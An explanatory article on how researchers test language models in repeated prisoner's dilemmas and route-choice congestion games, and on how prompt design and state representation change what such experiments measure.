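# Testing language models in repeated games and route-choice games: how experimental design changes what is measured

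## Repeated games, route-choice games and how a language model plays them

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that takes in text and writes text in reply. Since about 2023, researchers have tested these models as players in games that economists study, where each player picks an option and everyone's score depends on all the players' choices. The same players usually play many rounds together. An experimenter describes the rules and earlier results in words, the model replies with a move, and an ordinary program keeps score.

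Some researchers run these tests to measure competence. Others want to predict how models will behave once people let them negotiate and buy things on their behalf, which Affonso (2026) expects people to do (*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*). Others want to simulate people. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reviews examples of such simulations, from a small town of 25 model-driven residents to road traffic.

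### The prisoner's dilemma and the terms that go with it

In economics, a game consists of players, their options, and a rule that determines each player's payoff from everyone's choices. Payoffs here are points. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In Affonso's version, J is the cooperative option and F is the selfish one, which game theorists call defecting. The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff.

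| | Player 2 picks J | Player 2 picks F |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks J | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 picks F | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Player 2 picks J. Player 1 then gets 3 from J and 5 from F, so F is the best response, meaning the option that pays most given what the others do. If Player 2 picks F, Player 1 gets 0 from J and 1 from F, and F is again the best response. An option that pays more than every alternative, whatever the others choose, is strictly dominant. (A weakly dominant option never pays less than an alternative and sometimes pays more, so it can tie.)

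Player 2 faces the same payoffs, so two players who follow their own interest both pick F and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both picked J. Both picking F is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If both pick J, either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by switching to F, so that is not an equilibrium.

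A player's regret in a round is how much more they would have earned by making the best available choice, if the other players' choices had stayed the same. When both players pick J, each has a regret of 2. A player who picks J when the other picks F has a regret of 1. A player who picks F never has any regret, because F is dominant.

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game for many rounds and can react to earlier rounds. This allows strategies such as tit-for-tat, which starts with J and then copies the other player's last move. Whether cooperation makes sense depends a great deal on how the game ends. If both players know that round ten is the last, neither can punish the other for choosing F in that round, so both should pick F. Round nine then cannot influence round ten, so both should pick F in round nine too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. This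 reasoning is called backward induction, and people do not follow it completely. Affonso cites experiments in which 10 to 20 percent of people still cooperate in the final round.

The argument fails if the players don't know which round is the last. Suppose both players pick J until one of them picks F, and both pick F from then on. The player who first picks F gains 2 points in that round (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). So neither player gains by ending the cooperation if they expect at least one more round on average, which requires the chance of another round to be at least one half. Experimenters often set this chance much higher. The prompt in *The Memory Curse* (2026) gives a 99 percent chance of another round.

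Per-round regret leaves all of this out because it holds the other player's choice fixed and counts only the current round's payoff. Two players who cooperate for ten rounds earn 30 points each and have a regret of 2 in every round, while two who defect throughout earn 10 points each and have no regret. When researchers add up regret over a whole game and use the total as a score, the pair that earns less therefore gets the better score.

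### Eighteen drivers and a free link

Route-choice games are many-player congestion games, in which the cost of an option rises with the number of players who choose it. In the example that matters most for language models, 18 drivers travel from O to D at the same time, either through point L or through point R. Each route has a narrow stretch, which costs each driver 10 points times the number of drivers on it, and a wide stretch, which costs a flat 210 points. The narrow stretch comes first on O-L-D and last on O-R-D. A route with n drivers therefore costs each of them 10n + 210 points.

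If nine drivers take each route, each driver's cost is 10 × 9 + 210 = 300. A driver who switches becomes the tenth on the other route and has a cost of 310, so the 9–9 split is a Nash equilibrium. The rules don't determine which nine drivers take each route, and there are 48,620 ways to assign them. In another equilibrium, every driver chooses a route by tossing a fair coin, and each has an expected cost of 305.

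Drivers may never reach the 9–9 equilibrium if they all revise their routes at once. Suppose 13 drivers chose O-R-D and 5 chose O-L-D. The 13 paid 340 each, and any one of them could have paid 270 by being the sixth on the other route, a regret of 70. If all 13 switch in the next round, all 18 drivers end up on O-L-D and pay 390 each. If everyone reacts to that, they all switch to O-R-D. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) built the language-model version of this game. Their paper, *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, cites a standard theorem that best responses lead to equilibrium in games of this type, but the guarantee only covers players who revise one at a time.

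Now add a one-way link from L to R that costs nothing. Drivers have a third route, O-L-R-D, which uses both narrow stretches and skips both wide ones. To see what a single driver should do, let the other 17 do anything at all. Say that x of them use the narrow stretch O-L and y of them use the narrow stretch R-D, where a driver on the link counts in both. The driver's options cost:

- O-L-D: 10(x + 1) + 210
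- O-R-D: 210 + 10(y + 1)
- O-L-R-D: 10(x + 1) + 10(y + 1)

Compared with O-L-D, the linked route replaces the fixed 210 points with 10(y + 1). Since y is at most 17, this is at most 180, so the linked route saves at least 30 points. The same holds for O-R-D, with x in place of y. The linked route therefore has the lowest total whatever the other drivers do, and all 18 drivers should take it. Each driver's total is then 180 + 180 = 360 points, up from 300 without the link. A driver who switches to another route alone has a total of 390.

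This is Braess's paradox, named after the mathematician who showed in 1968 that extra road capacity can leave every driver worse off. Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2010) mentions major road improvements in central Stuttgart that failed to bring the expected benefits. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a dominant choice leads everyone to one result even though they would all prefer another. If the drivers agreed to ignore the link and split 9–9, each would be back at 300, but any one driver could then save 110 by breaking the agreement.

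Goodyear and colleagues call the linked route "a weak dominant strategy". With 18 drivers it is strictly dominant, because a tie would need 21 drivers, enough to bring the narrow stretch up to 210. This error changes none of their results, but the distinction affects how to interpret them. A driver on the link has zero regret in every round, whatever the other 17 do, so no prediction about the others can justify taking another route for that round's payoff. A player who can do the arithmetic could therefore choose correctly in round one. In the two-route network, the best choice depends entirely on where the others go, and a player has little besides the earlier rounds to predict that from.

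The effect of adding the link depends on the number of drivers as well as the map. With 10 drivers, everyone benefits, because they all take the link and each pays 200 instead of 260. With 24, taking the link is no longer a dominant strategy, as Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues (2007) note in *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game*. Rapoport, Gisches and Mak (2022), in *Strategic Decisions in Directed Networks*, describe groups of 40 on the same roads. The link is nearly empty in equilibrium at that size, and about 90 percent of participants did avoid it.

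### What people did on these roads

Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, tested the paradox on 108 student volunteers in six groups of 18. Each group played 40 rounds without the link and 40 with it, three groups in that order and three in the reverse. After every round, participants learned how many people had taken each route and how many points they themselves had earned. Each participant earned 420 points minus their travel cost, so equilibrium play earned 120 points a round without the link and 60 with it. The amount of real money participants received depended on their points.

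Without the link, drivers split almost evenly between the two routes, averaging 9.02 on one and 8.98 on the other. With the link, an average of 14.82 of the 18 drivers took the linked route, according to figures reproduced by Goodyear and colleagues, and the rest split about evenly between the two original routes. Which network came first made no difference.

The figure of 14.82 is an average over all 40 rounds, and choices were still shifting during most of them. Aoki and colleagues report that every participant in all six groups was on the link by round 40. People therefore reached the equilibrium slowly, and the average includes the rounds it took them to get there. This means a simulated group can match the equilibrium without matching people. If all 18 simulated drivers took the link from the first round, they would match the theory but miss the human average by more than three drivers.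 The two-route average of nine is also compatible with wide swings from round to round, and Gisches and Rapoport list persistent variability in traffic among the main findings of the 2009 experiment.

Aoki and colleagues replicated the basic result with eight groups of 18 in Japan. Most participants again converged on the link, though a few kept to other routes until the end. Before trying the link, 83 of the 144 participants said they preferred the network that had it, but after 40 rounds on that network, only 10 did.

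Convergence was weaker in the second experiment of the 2009 paper, where extra links brought the number of routes to five. After 80 rounds, only about two thirds of the participants were on the equilibrium routes. Human convergence on the small network is therefore a solid benchmark for that network, but probably not much of a guide to others.

Equilibrium predicts the behavior of a crowd of 18 fairly well, yet pairs of people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma often depart from it. Rapoport, Gisches and Mak argue that this is because large groups are simpler. In a pair, each player can reward or punish the other, and fairness and reciprocity shape much of the play. In a crowd, nobody can aim a punishment at one person, so players come to treat the rest of the group as their environment and respond to overall numbers. They admit that their case for calling this more "rational" is shaky. If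 they are right, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a route-choice game also test different things in a language model, and good play in one is weak evidence about the other.

### One round with a language model

Unlike a human participant, a language model called through the usual programming interface does not remember the last round. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who use its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the caller sends the full conversation with every request. (A newer option, still in beta, stores the conversation for a few minutes.) The guide adds that earlier replies in that conversation need not have come from the model. In a game experiment, the model's only record of earlier rounds is therefore what the experimenter writes into the prompt, the text sent to the model.

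*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) used a loop that later work has largely kept. A program combines the rules, the history so far and a question into one prompt, collects the model's answer, updates the history and starts again. Here is round four of the two-route game as Goodyear and colleagues set it up, with 18 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o as the drivers.

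1. The program makes a separate call to the model for each driver. Nothing carries over from round three.
2. Each prompt opens with the rules, which the researchers adapted from the instructions in the human experiment. There are 18 participants and 40 identical rounds. The text lists the road segments with their costs, works through an example, and says that each driver starts the round with 400 points (the people had 420) and should maximise their payoff.
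3. Next comes the state representation, the text that tells the model what happened in earlier rounds. In one version a driver reads that in round one it chose O-R-D, that 13 drivers took that route and 5 the other, and that its payoff was 60. Similar entries follow for rounds two and three.
4. The prompt ends with a request to think step by step and to name a route in JSON, a rigid text format that programs can read.
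5. The model writes out some reasoning and then an answer. The program picks out the route and ignores the reasoning when it computes the result.
6. Once it has all 18 routes, the program counts them. Suppose 11 drivers chose O-R-D and 7 chose O-L-D. The 11 pay 320 and earn 80, with a regret of 30, because a switch would have cost them only 290. The 7 pay 280 and earn 120, with no regret.
7. The program adds these results to each driver's record, and the new record goes into the prompts for round five.

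A run, one complete play of the repeated game by one group, takes 40 × 18 = 720 such answers.

Two-player games use the same loop with shorter prompts. Affonso gives an example from round seven of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt includes the payoffs (3, 0, 5 and 1), the total number of rounds, and the history of the first six rounds, in which the model picked J every time and the other player picked J four times and then F twice. It ends with a request for the model's choice in this round.

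### Where the experimenter has to choose

Almost every step of that loop contains a decision that the theory of the game leaves open. Some of the decisions settle which game the players are in:

- Who else is playing. Affonso set models against one another and against fixed rules such as tit-for-tat, while Goodyear and colleagues filled every seat with the same model.
- How the game ends, and what the players know about it. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses 50 rounds in one setting and, in another, a 5 percent chance of stopping after every turn, which makes 20 rounds on average.
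- What a player learns after each round. This can matter less than it seems to. In the two-route network a driver who earned 60 out of 400 paid 340, so 13 drivers must have been on that road and 5 on the other, even if nobody reports the counts.

The remaining decisions leave the game as it is and concern what reaches the model and what counts as its answer:

- How much of the past to include. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) describes games of rock-paper-scissors that last 300 rounds, with the complete history in every prompt. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) includes only the last ten trials, partly as an approximation to human working memory and partly to save time and money.
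- What form to give it. The history can be a running chat or a compact record, with payoffs or with regrets, and Goodyear and colleagues compared eight such formats.
- What to call the options. Models can favour a label for reasons that have nothing to do with payoffs. Akata and colleagues used the neutral letters F and J throughout; Affonso drew letter pairs at random from a set of six and shuffled the order as well.
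- How to describe the player and its aim. The prompts in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) open with a persona, a description of who the player is or what it wants, and also disclose the partner's policy.
- How the rest of the prompt reads. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* gives the example of a prompt that praises defection, which would bias the data. Its researchers tried several neutral wordings in a pilot study and kept the one with the most consistent results.
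- Whether the model reasons before it answers. Akata and colleagues allowed a single token, a word or piece of a word. *The Memory Curse* allows up to 500 words of reasoning and then requires the move on a new line in a fixed format.
- How much chance to allow in the replies. A setting called temperature controls this. At 0 the model nearly always gives its likeliest answer, and higher values bring more variety. Akata and colleagues chose 0, and both Affonso and Goodyear and colleagues chose 1.
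- What to do with an answer that the program cannot read. The researchers behind *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* ask again, up to three times.
- How many runs to collect. Affonso has five trials for each pairing of the 16 mostly cheaper models in each game, but only one for each combination of frontier model, game and opponent, and notes that the estimates for the frontier models are less precise as a result.

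## Early findings and the differing set-ups behind them

Early studies used different designs and reached different conclusions about the models. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection. In a 100-round version, other models cooperated at least as much as people usually do. In one traffic study, simulated commuters kept moving in large numbers from one road to the other, while in another they reached equilibrium within about a week.

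The models named in these studies came out between 2022 and 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the results below are not a guide to how current models play. The designs are still worth studying because they show how hard it is to identify what led to a study's conclusion.

### After the first defection

Akata and colleagues tested three OpenAI models in the first version of their paper, posted in May 2023. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 covers five: GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They left six smaller models out of the main experiments because these picked whichever option came first in the prompt more than 95 percent of the time.

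In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperating players earned 8 points each and two defecting players earned 5 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the other player earned nothing. All players were told there would be ten rounds. The models played one another and three simple programs: one always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected in round one and then cooperated in the other nine. Against this last program, GPT-4 cooperated in round one, earning nothing, and then defected in every remaining round.

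Akata and colleagues call this play unforgiving and selfish, but it earned GPT-4 more points than forgiving would have. GPT-4 finished with 90 points, where a return to cooperation would have given it 72, and the other player finished with 10 instead of 82. The other player was a program that would cooperate after its one defection whatever GPT-4 did, so defecting was the best response in every round. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and cooperate otherwise, it defected from the start, which earns 95 points.

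The word "selfish" fits the rest of the results less well. GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with the program that always cooperated and with another copy of itself, even in the last round, where backward induction leads to defection. Game theorists call GPT-4's pattern grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting for the rest of the game. Claude 2 defected in at least 80 percent of rounds against every opponent.

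Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, ran much longer games with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Each game lasted 100 rounds and used the payoffs from the example in the previous section (3, 0, 5 and 1). The researchers repeated every condition 100 times. The opponent was a program that cooperated with a fixed probability in each game, and the researchers varied this probability from 0 to 1 between games.

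The three models played quite differently. Llama 2 hardly cooperated until its opponent cooperated more than 40 percent of the time, and then its cooperation rose steeply. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40 percent of rounds even with hostile opponents, but never reached full cooperation with friendly ones. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 percent of the time with any opponent that defected at all, but nearly 100 percent of the time with one that never did. The researchers conclude that, overall, the models behave "at least as cooperatively as the typical human player", though they describe Llama 3 as exploitative.

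They also compared each model's moves with a set of standard strategies. Llama 3 most closely matched grim trigger, whatever the opponent's rate of cooperation. A pure grim-trigger player facing an opponent that cooperates 90 percent of the time will see the first defection after about ten rounds on average, and so will cooperate in only about 10 rounds out of 100. Against an opponent that never defects, the same player cooperates in all 100. Llama 3's jump therefore doesn't require a change of strategy. One study labelled GPT-4 "unforgiving" for much the same pattern of play that the other counted as more cooperative than people's against hostile opponents, because people facing such opponents tend to defect from the start.

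The random opponents further complicate the comparison with people. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p points on average and cooperating earns 3p. Cooperating therefore earns 1 + p fewer points on average in each round, and because the opponent's moves are random, it can't make the opponent more likely to cooperate later. The human figures that Fontana and colleagues cite come from experiments in which people played other people, who can return a favour. A model that cooperates with a random program may be nicer than those people, or it may have failed to detect that its choices don't influence the opponent.

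### Understanding the game and acting on it

Any sequence of moves in a prisoner's dilemma could come from a strategy or from a misreading of the rules. Fontana and colleagues therefore tested the model's comprehension separately. In three games of 100 rounds against an opponent that chose at random, they asked the model factual questions at every round. Some questions were about the rules, such as the lowest payoff a player can get in one round. Others were about the sequence of play, such as which action player A chose in round 5, or about the current state, such as player B's total. Most accuracy scores were between 80 and 100 percent.

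An earlier version of the prompt listed past rounds without totals, so Llama 2 had to add up the points itself and often got the sums wrong. Once the researchers added totals to the prompt, it answered questions about them almost perfectly. The researchers describe these as totals for the whole game, but in their example prompt the totals cover only the five rounds shown and leave out the first of the six played.

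Comprehension questions detect one kind of failure, but a model can answer all of them and still play strangely, as Llama 2 did against a program that always defected. It moved to steady defection within five to ten rounds. If the prompt contained the full history, however, it soon began to cooperate again, and after round 50 it cooperated all the time. It kept defecting to the end when the prompt contained only the last ten rounds. The researchers suggest that Llama 2 may be biased towards positive words such as "cooperate" and may have trouble drawing conclusions from long prompts, but they did not test these explanations separately.

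They then used the ten-round window for all three models in the main experiment. This was reasonable, but they had chosen the window because it made Llama 2 play in a way they considered logical, so Llama 2's results are partly a product of that tuning. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played the same way with either history. A ten-round game like Akata and colleagues' would also have ended before the drift back to cooperation could appear.

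Akata and colleagues found a different gap between understanding and play in the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. If both pick the first player's favourite, that player earns 10 points and the other earns 7. If both pick the second player's favourite, the payoffs are reversed, and if they pick differently, neither earns anything. People often solve this by taking turns. The researchers paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options, but GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time. The two matched in only half the rounds, so GPT-4 earned 50 points instead of the 85 it would have earned by following the alternation. Its inflexibility lowered both players' scores, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it had lowered only the other player's.

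GPT-4 nevertheless predicted the other player's alternation correctly from round five when the researchers asked it for that player's next move. When they asked it to predict the moves as an outside observer of the same game, it was correct from round three. They then had GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own. With this prompt it began to alternate in round five, and the two players matched in eight rounds out of ten.

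In an online experiment, 195 people played ten rounds of each game against GPT-4, which was given the plain prompt for some participants and the predict-first prompt for others. In the battle of the sexes, participants coordinated more often with the predict-first version and scored about 0.7 points more per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was slightly more common with the predict-first version, but participants' scores did not differ detectably.

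These results are slightly at odds with the researchers' claim that GPT-4's behaviour does not depend on individual prompts. When they reran the games with other labels, units and cover stories, the behaviour mostly stayed the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation with the program that defected once stayed at or below 10 percent in all but two variants of labels and units. Yet asking for a prediction first changed GPT-4's play in one game, and in the other, telling it that the other player can make mistakes was enough for it to start cooperating again. GPT-4's play was most likely robust to changes of wording but not to changes in what it knew about the other player or worked out before answering. The remark about mistakes arguably gave it new information about the opponent, so it may have changed the design of the game and not just its presentation.

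### Commuters who swing and commuters who settle

The early traffic studies have conflicting findings about stability. *AI-Driven Day-to-Day Route Choice* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) simulated 16 commuters who chose between two roads every day for 100 days. The simulated driver, LLMTraveler, used five different models in turn. In the simplest of five scenarios, each road took 6 minutes plus 2 minutes for every driver on it. The equilibrium is eight drivers on each road, with a travel time of 22 minutes.

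Each prompt began with a persona that included a name, an age group, an income level, an attitude to risk and a few personality traits. It then gave yesterday's travel times on both roads, how often the driver had taken each road so far, and a smoothed average of past travel times. After each new observation, the program updated this average by adding 20 percent of the new travel time to 80 percent of the old average, so older times counted for less. The prompt also told the driver to think step by step and to consider less explored options.

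The table shows travel times on the first road in the simplest scenario. The human figures come from an earlier laboratory experiment whose set-up Wang and colleagues followed closely.

| Drivers | Average time, in minutes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22.08 | 3.55 |
| GPT-4o | 22.29 | 13.23 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 23.07 | 6.18 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 23.66 | 4.66 |
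| GPT-3.5 | 23.96 | 5.26 |
| Yi-medium | 26.73 | 4.97 |

GPT-4o had the best average of the five models and by far the largest swings. If all 16 drivers moved together and spent half the days on each road, the average would be 22 and the standard deviation 16, so GPT-4o was not far from the worst possible case. In one example in the paper, the previous day's travel time was 6 minutes on one road and 38 on the other, which means that all 16 drivers were on the same road.

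The personas were supposed to prevent this by making the drivers differ, but Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o tended to choose the same road whatever the persona. The temperature was 0, which removed another source of variety. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* cites this study as evidence of instability and suggests that randomness in the models' output amplifies such fluctuations. Randomness can hardly be the main cause at temperature 0. It seems more likely that the drivers were so alike that, given similar histories, they all switched roads at once.

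GPT-4o, which had shown the largest swings in the first experiment, was the most stable model in the second. For this experiment, Wang and colleagues used a larger network with five routes for each trip and 85 simulated drivers, each representing 20 travellers. They also raised the temperature to 0.5 and added the words "you are selfish" to the persona. By day 100, GPT-4o's drivers had almost stopped changing routes, while most of the other models still showed some switching.

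*LLM-ABM for Transportation* (Liu, Yang and Yin, 2025) reports a game in which 40 drivers chose between two roads. The first took 20 minutes plus 3 for every driver on it, and the second took 40 minutes plus 1 for every driver on it. On the first day, all 40 drivers took the first road, which is quicker when empty, and the trip took 140 minutes. Some then switched while others stayed, so the second road was not overloaded. After six days, 15 drivers were on the first road and 25 on the second, with a travel time of 65 minutes on both. This split held until the simulation ended on day 20. It is an exact equilibrium, because a driver who switched would need 68 minutes on the first road or 66 on the second.

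The prompts helped to bring this about. Liu and colleagues gave their agents behavioural inertia, a reluctance to change habits without good reason, and made them aware that other travellers adjust too. Both features are realistic, but they also counteract the mass switching between roads that kept GPT-4o's drivers from settling. In a companion experiment, 40 agents chose when to leave for work and had to pass a bottleneck. Without the awareness of other travellers, they left earlier and earlier to escape congestion that shifted with them. Without inertia, they overreacted to delays, and their choices converged slowly or not at all. The researchers describe this test only briefly, give no numbers for it, and did not repeat it for the choice of road. Inertia probably steadied the road game as well, but nobody has shown that it did.

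*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* offers some indirect support. The study used one model instance to represent a group of identical travellers and asked it what share of the group should take each route. When the model set the shares itself, traffic stayed unstable. When the model only named the routes to use more and a fixed formula adjusted the shares, traffic settled near equilibrium. The formula's steps can shrink over time, so some of this stability is built in. However, shrinking steps alone do not determine where traffic settles, so the fact that it settled near equilibrium is more informative than the stability itself.

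### Fitting simulated drivers to real ones

Simulated drivers may form a stable crowd without any of them behaving like a particular person. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior*, therefore tried to reproduce individual people. They used data from a 160-round experiment in which 15 participants chose between a shared expressway and a local road. Nine participants had one local road and the other six had another. The researchers fitted a simulated driver to each participant using the first 80 rounds and tested it on the last 80.

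GPT-4o played the drivers and was also used to fit each driver to a person's choices. Each driver had a memory of its last 4 and last 24 trips, and a persona that a second GPT-4o agent kept rewriting. After every round, this agent checked how well the persona reproduced the person's last eight choices. It noted what might be wrong with the persona for each choice it got wrong, condensed these notes into several candidate rewrites, and tested them on the same eight rounds. If the best candidate beat the current persona, the agent merged it with a description based on a longer stretch of the person's history, so that a few odd choices would not distort the result.

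The fitted drivers predicted 65.5 percent of the choices in the test rounds. A driver with a plain memory and no fitted persona predicted 54.9 percent, and one built to LLMTraveler's design predicted 41.3 percent. Random guessing would get about 50 percent right, so the LLMTraveler design's errors were systematic. It was least accurate for people who nearly always took the local road.

A simple rule, with no language model, would have achieved most of the fitted personas' accuracy. Liu and colleagues list how often each person took each road early and late in the experiment. The headings refer to 20 days, but the percentages are multiples of one eightieth, so they almost certainly cover the two halves of 80 rounds. A rule predicting that each person would always take the road they took more often in the first half would have been right about 62 percent of the time in the second half. The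 fitted personas did improve on this, particularly for people who changed their habits.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Liu and colleagues compared how often each person and each simulated driver switched routes after a slow trip and stayed after a fast one. The fitted drivers again came first, with an average similarity of 0.974 out of 1. But the LLMTraveler design (0.963) scored higher than the plain memory (0.945), which had been much better at predicting choices.

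### The set-ups side by side

All five studies gave the model a summarised history, a compact record without its own earlier replies. They agree on little else.

| | Akata and colleagues | Fontana and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, two roads | Liu and colleagues, 40 drivers | Liu and colleagues, fitted personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2, two older OpenAI models | Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, two Llama 3.1 models, Yi-medium | Not named | GPT-4o |
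| Rounds | 10 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 160, the last 80 as a test |
| History | All earlier rounds | Last 10 rounds, with totals | Smoothed average time and number of uses for each road | Recent trips and a general impression of usual times | Last 4 and last 24 trips |
| Feedback | Both players' moves and points | Both players' moves and points | Yesterday's times on both roads, and a bonus | Travel times from past trips | Own travel time and number of drivers on each road |
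| Persona | None | None | Demographics and personality | Habit and reluctance to change | Fitted to one person's choices |
| Temperature | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | Not given | Not given |
| Headline result | GPT-4 does not forgive a defection or take turns, unless the prompt changes | Models cooperate at least as much as people, Llama 3 least | Averages near equilibrium, but large swings with GPT-4o | Equal travel times after six days of adjustment | 65.5 percent of choices predicted |

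The two prisoner's dilemma studies also differed in ways the table doesn't show. In their basic prompt, Akata and colleagues labelled the options with neutral letters, asked for a one-token answer, and stated no goal. Fontana and colleagues called the options "Cooperate" and "Defect", told the model to collect as many points as possible in the long run, and asked for a reason only after the move. The payoffs and opponents differed too. GPT-4 never played the 100-round game, and Llama 3 never played against the program that defects once. We therefore can't tell whether GPT-4 was less forgiving than the later models or just had a harsher test.

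Fontana and colleagues attribute the contradictions in earlier work to untested prompts, short games and personas. They may be right, but they used different models as well as different methods, and they did not rerun any of the earlier experiments with their own models.

One model, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, appears in both studies. Both teams set it against a program that always defects. In Akata and colleagues' game it cooperated in all ten rounds and earned nothing. In Fontana and colleagues' game it was defecting consistently by about round ten. Since the model was the same, the cause almost certainly lies in the set-up, but the set-ups differ in at least seven ways. One is temperature, which can't be ruled out for Llama 2. Fontana and colleagues found much the same pattern of cooperation at three temperature settings, but they tested this only with Llama 3 and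 GPT-3.5, because the service they used had stopped offering Llama 2 by then.

The two road games are even harder to compare. Liu and colleagues do not name their model, which may or may not be one of the five that Wang and colleagues used. The number of drivers, travel-time formulas, game length, memory and personas also differ. There is therefore no evidence that the calm result came from a better model or from the prompt alone.

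Comparisons within a study are more reliable. Akata and colleagues changed only the prompt when they asked GPT-4 to predict first, so the new prompt caused the turn-taking that followed. Wang and colleagues gave five models the same prompt, so the differences in their swings come from the models. But that result is for one prompt, and GPT-4o might well have settled down if the prompt had included a line about habit.

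Researchers can't measure the effect of a design choice once and then correct everyone's results for it, because the effect can differ between models. Over a long game against a constant defector, the ten-round window made the difference between full cooperation and full defection for Llama 2 but made no difference for Llama 3.

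## State representation: what the model is shown of past rounds

Fontana and colleagues found the effect of the ten-round window while adjusting their prompts. Goodyear and colleagues tested the effect of history in a designed experiment, keeping the model, the roads and the number of drivers the same and changing only the state representation, which is the prompt's account of earlier rounds. On the network with the free link, an average of 4.74 of the 18 drivers took the link under one version of this account and 17.71 under another.

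### Three choices about the history

Goodyear and colleagues classify state representations by three choices that an experimenter has to make:

- Whose actions to include. A driver reads either about its own past routes only, or also about how many drivers took each route. Information about the others could help a driver anticipate them, but it also gives the model more to read and more to misinterpret.
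- How to express the result. The entry for each past round gives either the driver's payoff or its regret.
- Whether to include the conversation or only a record. A full-chat history is the whole exchange so far: the rules, the model's first reply with its reasoning, the result of round one, the second reply, and so on. A summarised history is a single list of results that follows the rules and leaves out the model's earlier replies.

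The idea of reporting regret comes from research on learning algorithms. Some algorithms receive only the payoff of the option they chose (bandit feedback), while others also receive the payoffs the other options would have given (full feedback). Regret gives more information than the first and less than the second. A driver with a regret of 70 knows how much better the best route was, but if there were two other routes, it doesn't know which to take.

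The three choices have two options each, which gives eight formats. The table shows the entry for a round in which a driver and 12 others took O-R-D and 5 drivers took O-L-D. Each entry can appear in a full chat or in a summarised history.

| | Payoff | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's actions | Your choice O-R-D; 13 on O-R-D, 5 on O-L-D; payoff 60 (PE) | Your choice O-R-D; 13 on O-R-D, 5 on O-L-D; regret 70 (RE) |
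| Own actions only | Your choice O-R-D; payoff 60 (PO) | Your choice O-R-D; regret 70 (RO) |

The letters in brackets are the paper's codes, where E stands for everyone's actions and O for the driver's own. One overview in the paper uses O for "others" instead. Readers who apply that definition to the results will reverse the effect of showing the model everyone's actions.

### Eight formats, two networks and an unknown number of runs

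In each run, all 18 copies of GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) received their history in the same format for all 40 rounds. They played on only one network per run, unlike the participants in the experiment by Rapoport and colleagues. The prompt always covered all previous rounds, so these results don't show the effect of shortening the history, which other researchers have studied since.

Goodyear and colleagues do not state how many runs they collected for each format. They mention 50 trials, but only for two simple learning algorithms that they used for comparison. They must have collected at least three runs for one format on the linked network, because they excluded two runs for which they could not calculate a trend and still reported a trend for that format.

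The missing number matters because the 18 drivers in a run react to one another. If a few happen to crowd one road early on, that can influence everyone's choices for the rest of the game. A run of 720 answers is therefore closer to one independent observation than to 720. Some of the differences below are large enough that a handful of runs would probably establish them. The small ones, such as 17.36 against 17.71 drivers, could easily be chance.

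### With the link

These are the average numbers of drivers on the linked route. People averaged 14.82, and in equilibrium all 18 drivers take it.

| What the history contains | Full chat | Summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's actions (PE) | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Payoffs, own actions only (PO) | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Regrets, everyone's actions (RE) | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Regrets, own actions only (RO) | 17.52 | 17.71 |

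The table allows twelve comparisons between formats that differ in only one of the three choices. In all twelve, more drivers used the link with the summary than with the chat, with regrets than with payoffs, or when the other drivers' actions were left out. But the sizes of the differences varied widely. Summarising the history added between 6.1 and 7.7 drivers in the first three rows and only 0.2 in the last. The average over the four rows, 5.4 drivers, is below the first three effects and far above the last.

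When agents saw only regrets and their own actions, an average of 17.52 drivers already took the link with the full chat, so a summary could have added at most half a driver. A summary might still have helped in a harder game. But this result does rule out the simplest explanation, that GPT-4o can't handle a long conversation, because it handled 40 rounds well when each result was a single regret.

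In the worst format, the full chat with payoffs and everyone's actions, fewer drivers took the link than the six expected if they had all picked one of the three routes at random. The average traffic in that format and the cost formulas imply that a driver on the link earned about 173 points in a typical round, compared with 79 on O-L-D and 74 on O-R-D. Even so, most drivers took the other two routes for 40 rounds.

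(As a group, the drivers generally earned less in the formats that brought them closer to equilibrium, as Braess's paradox implies. Whether closeness to equilibrium is a good measure of play is a separate question.)

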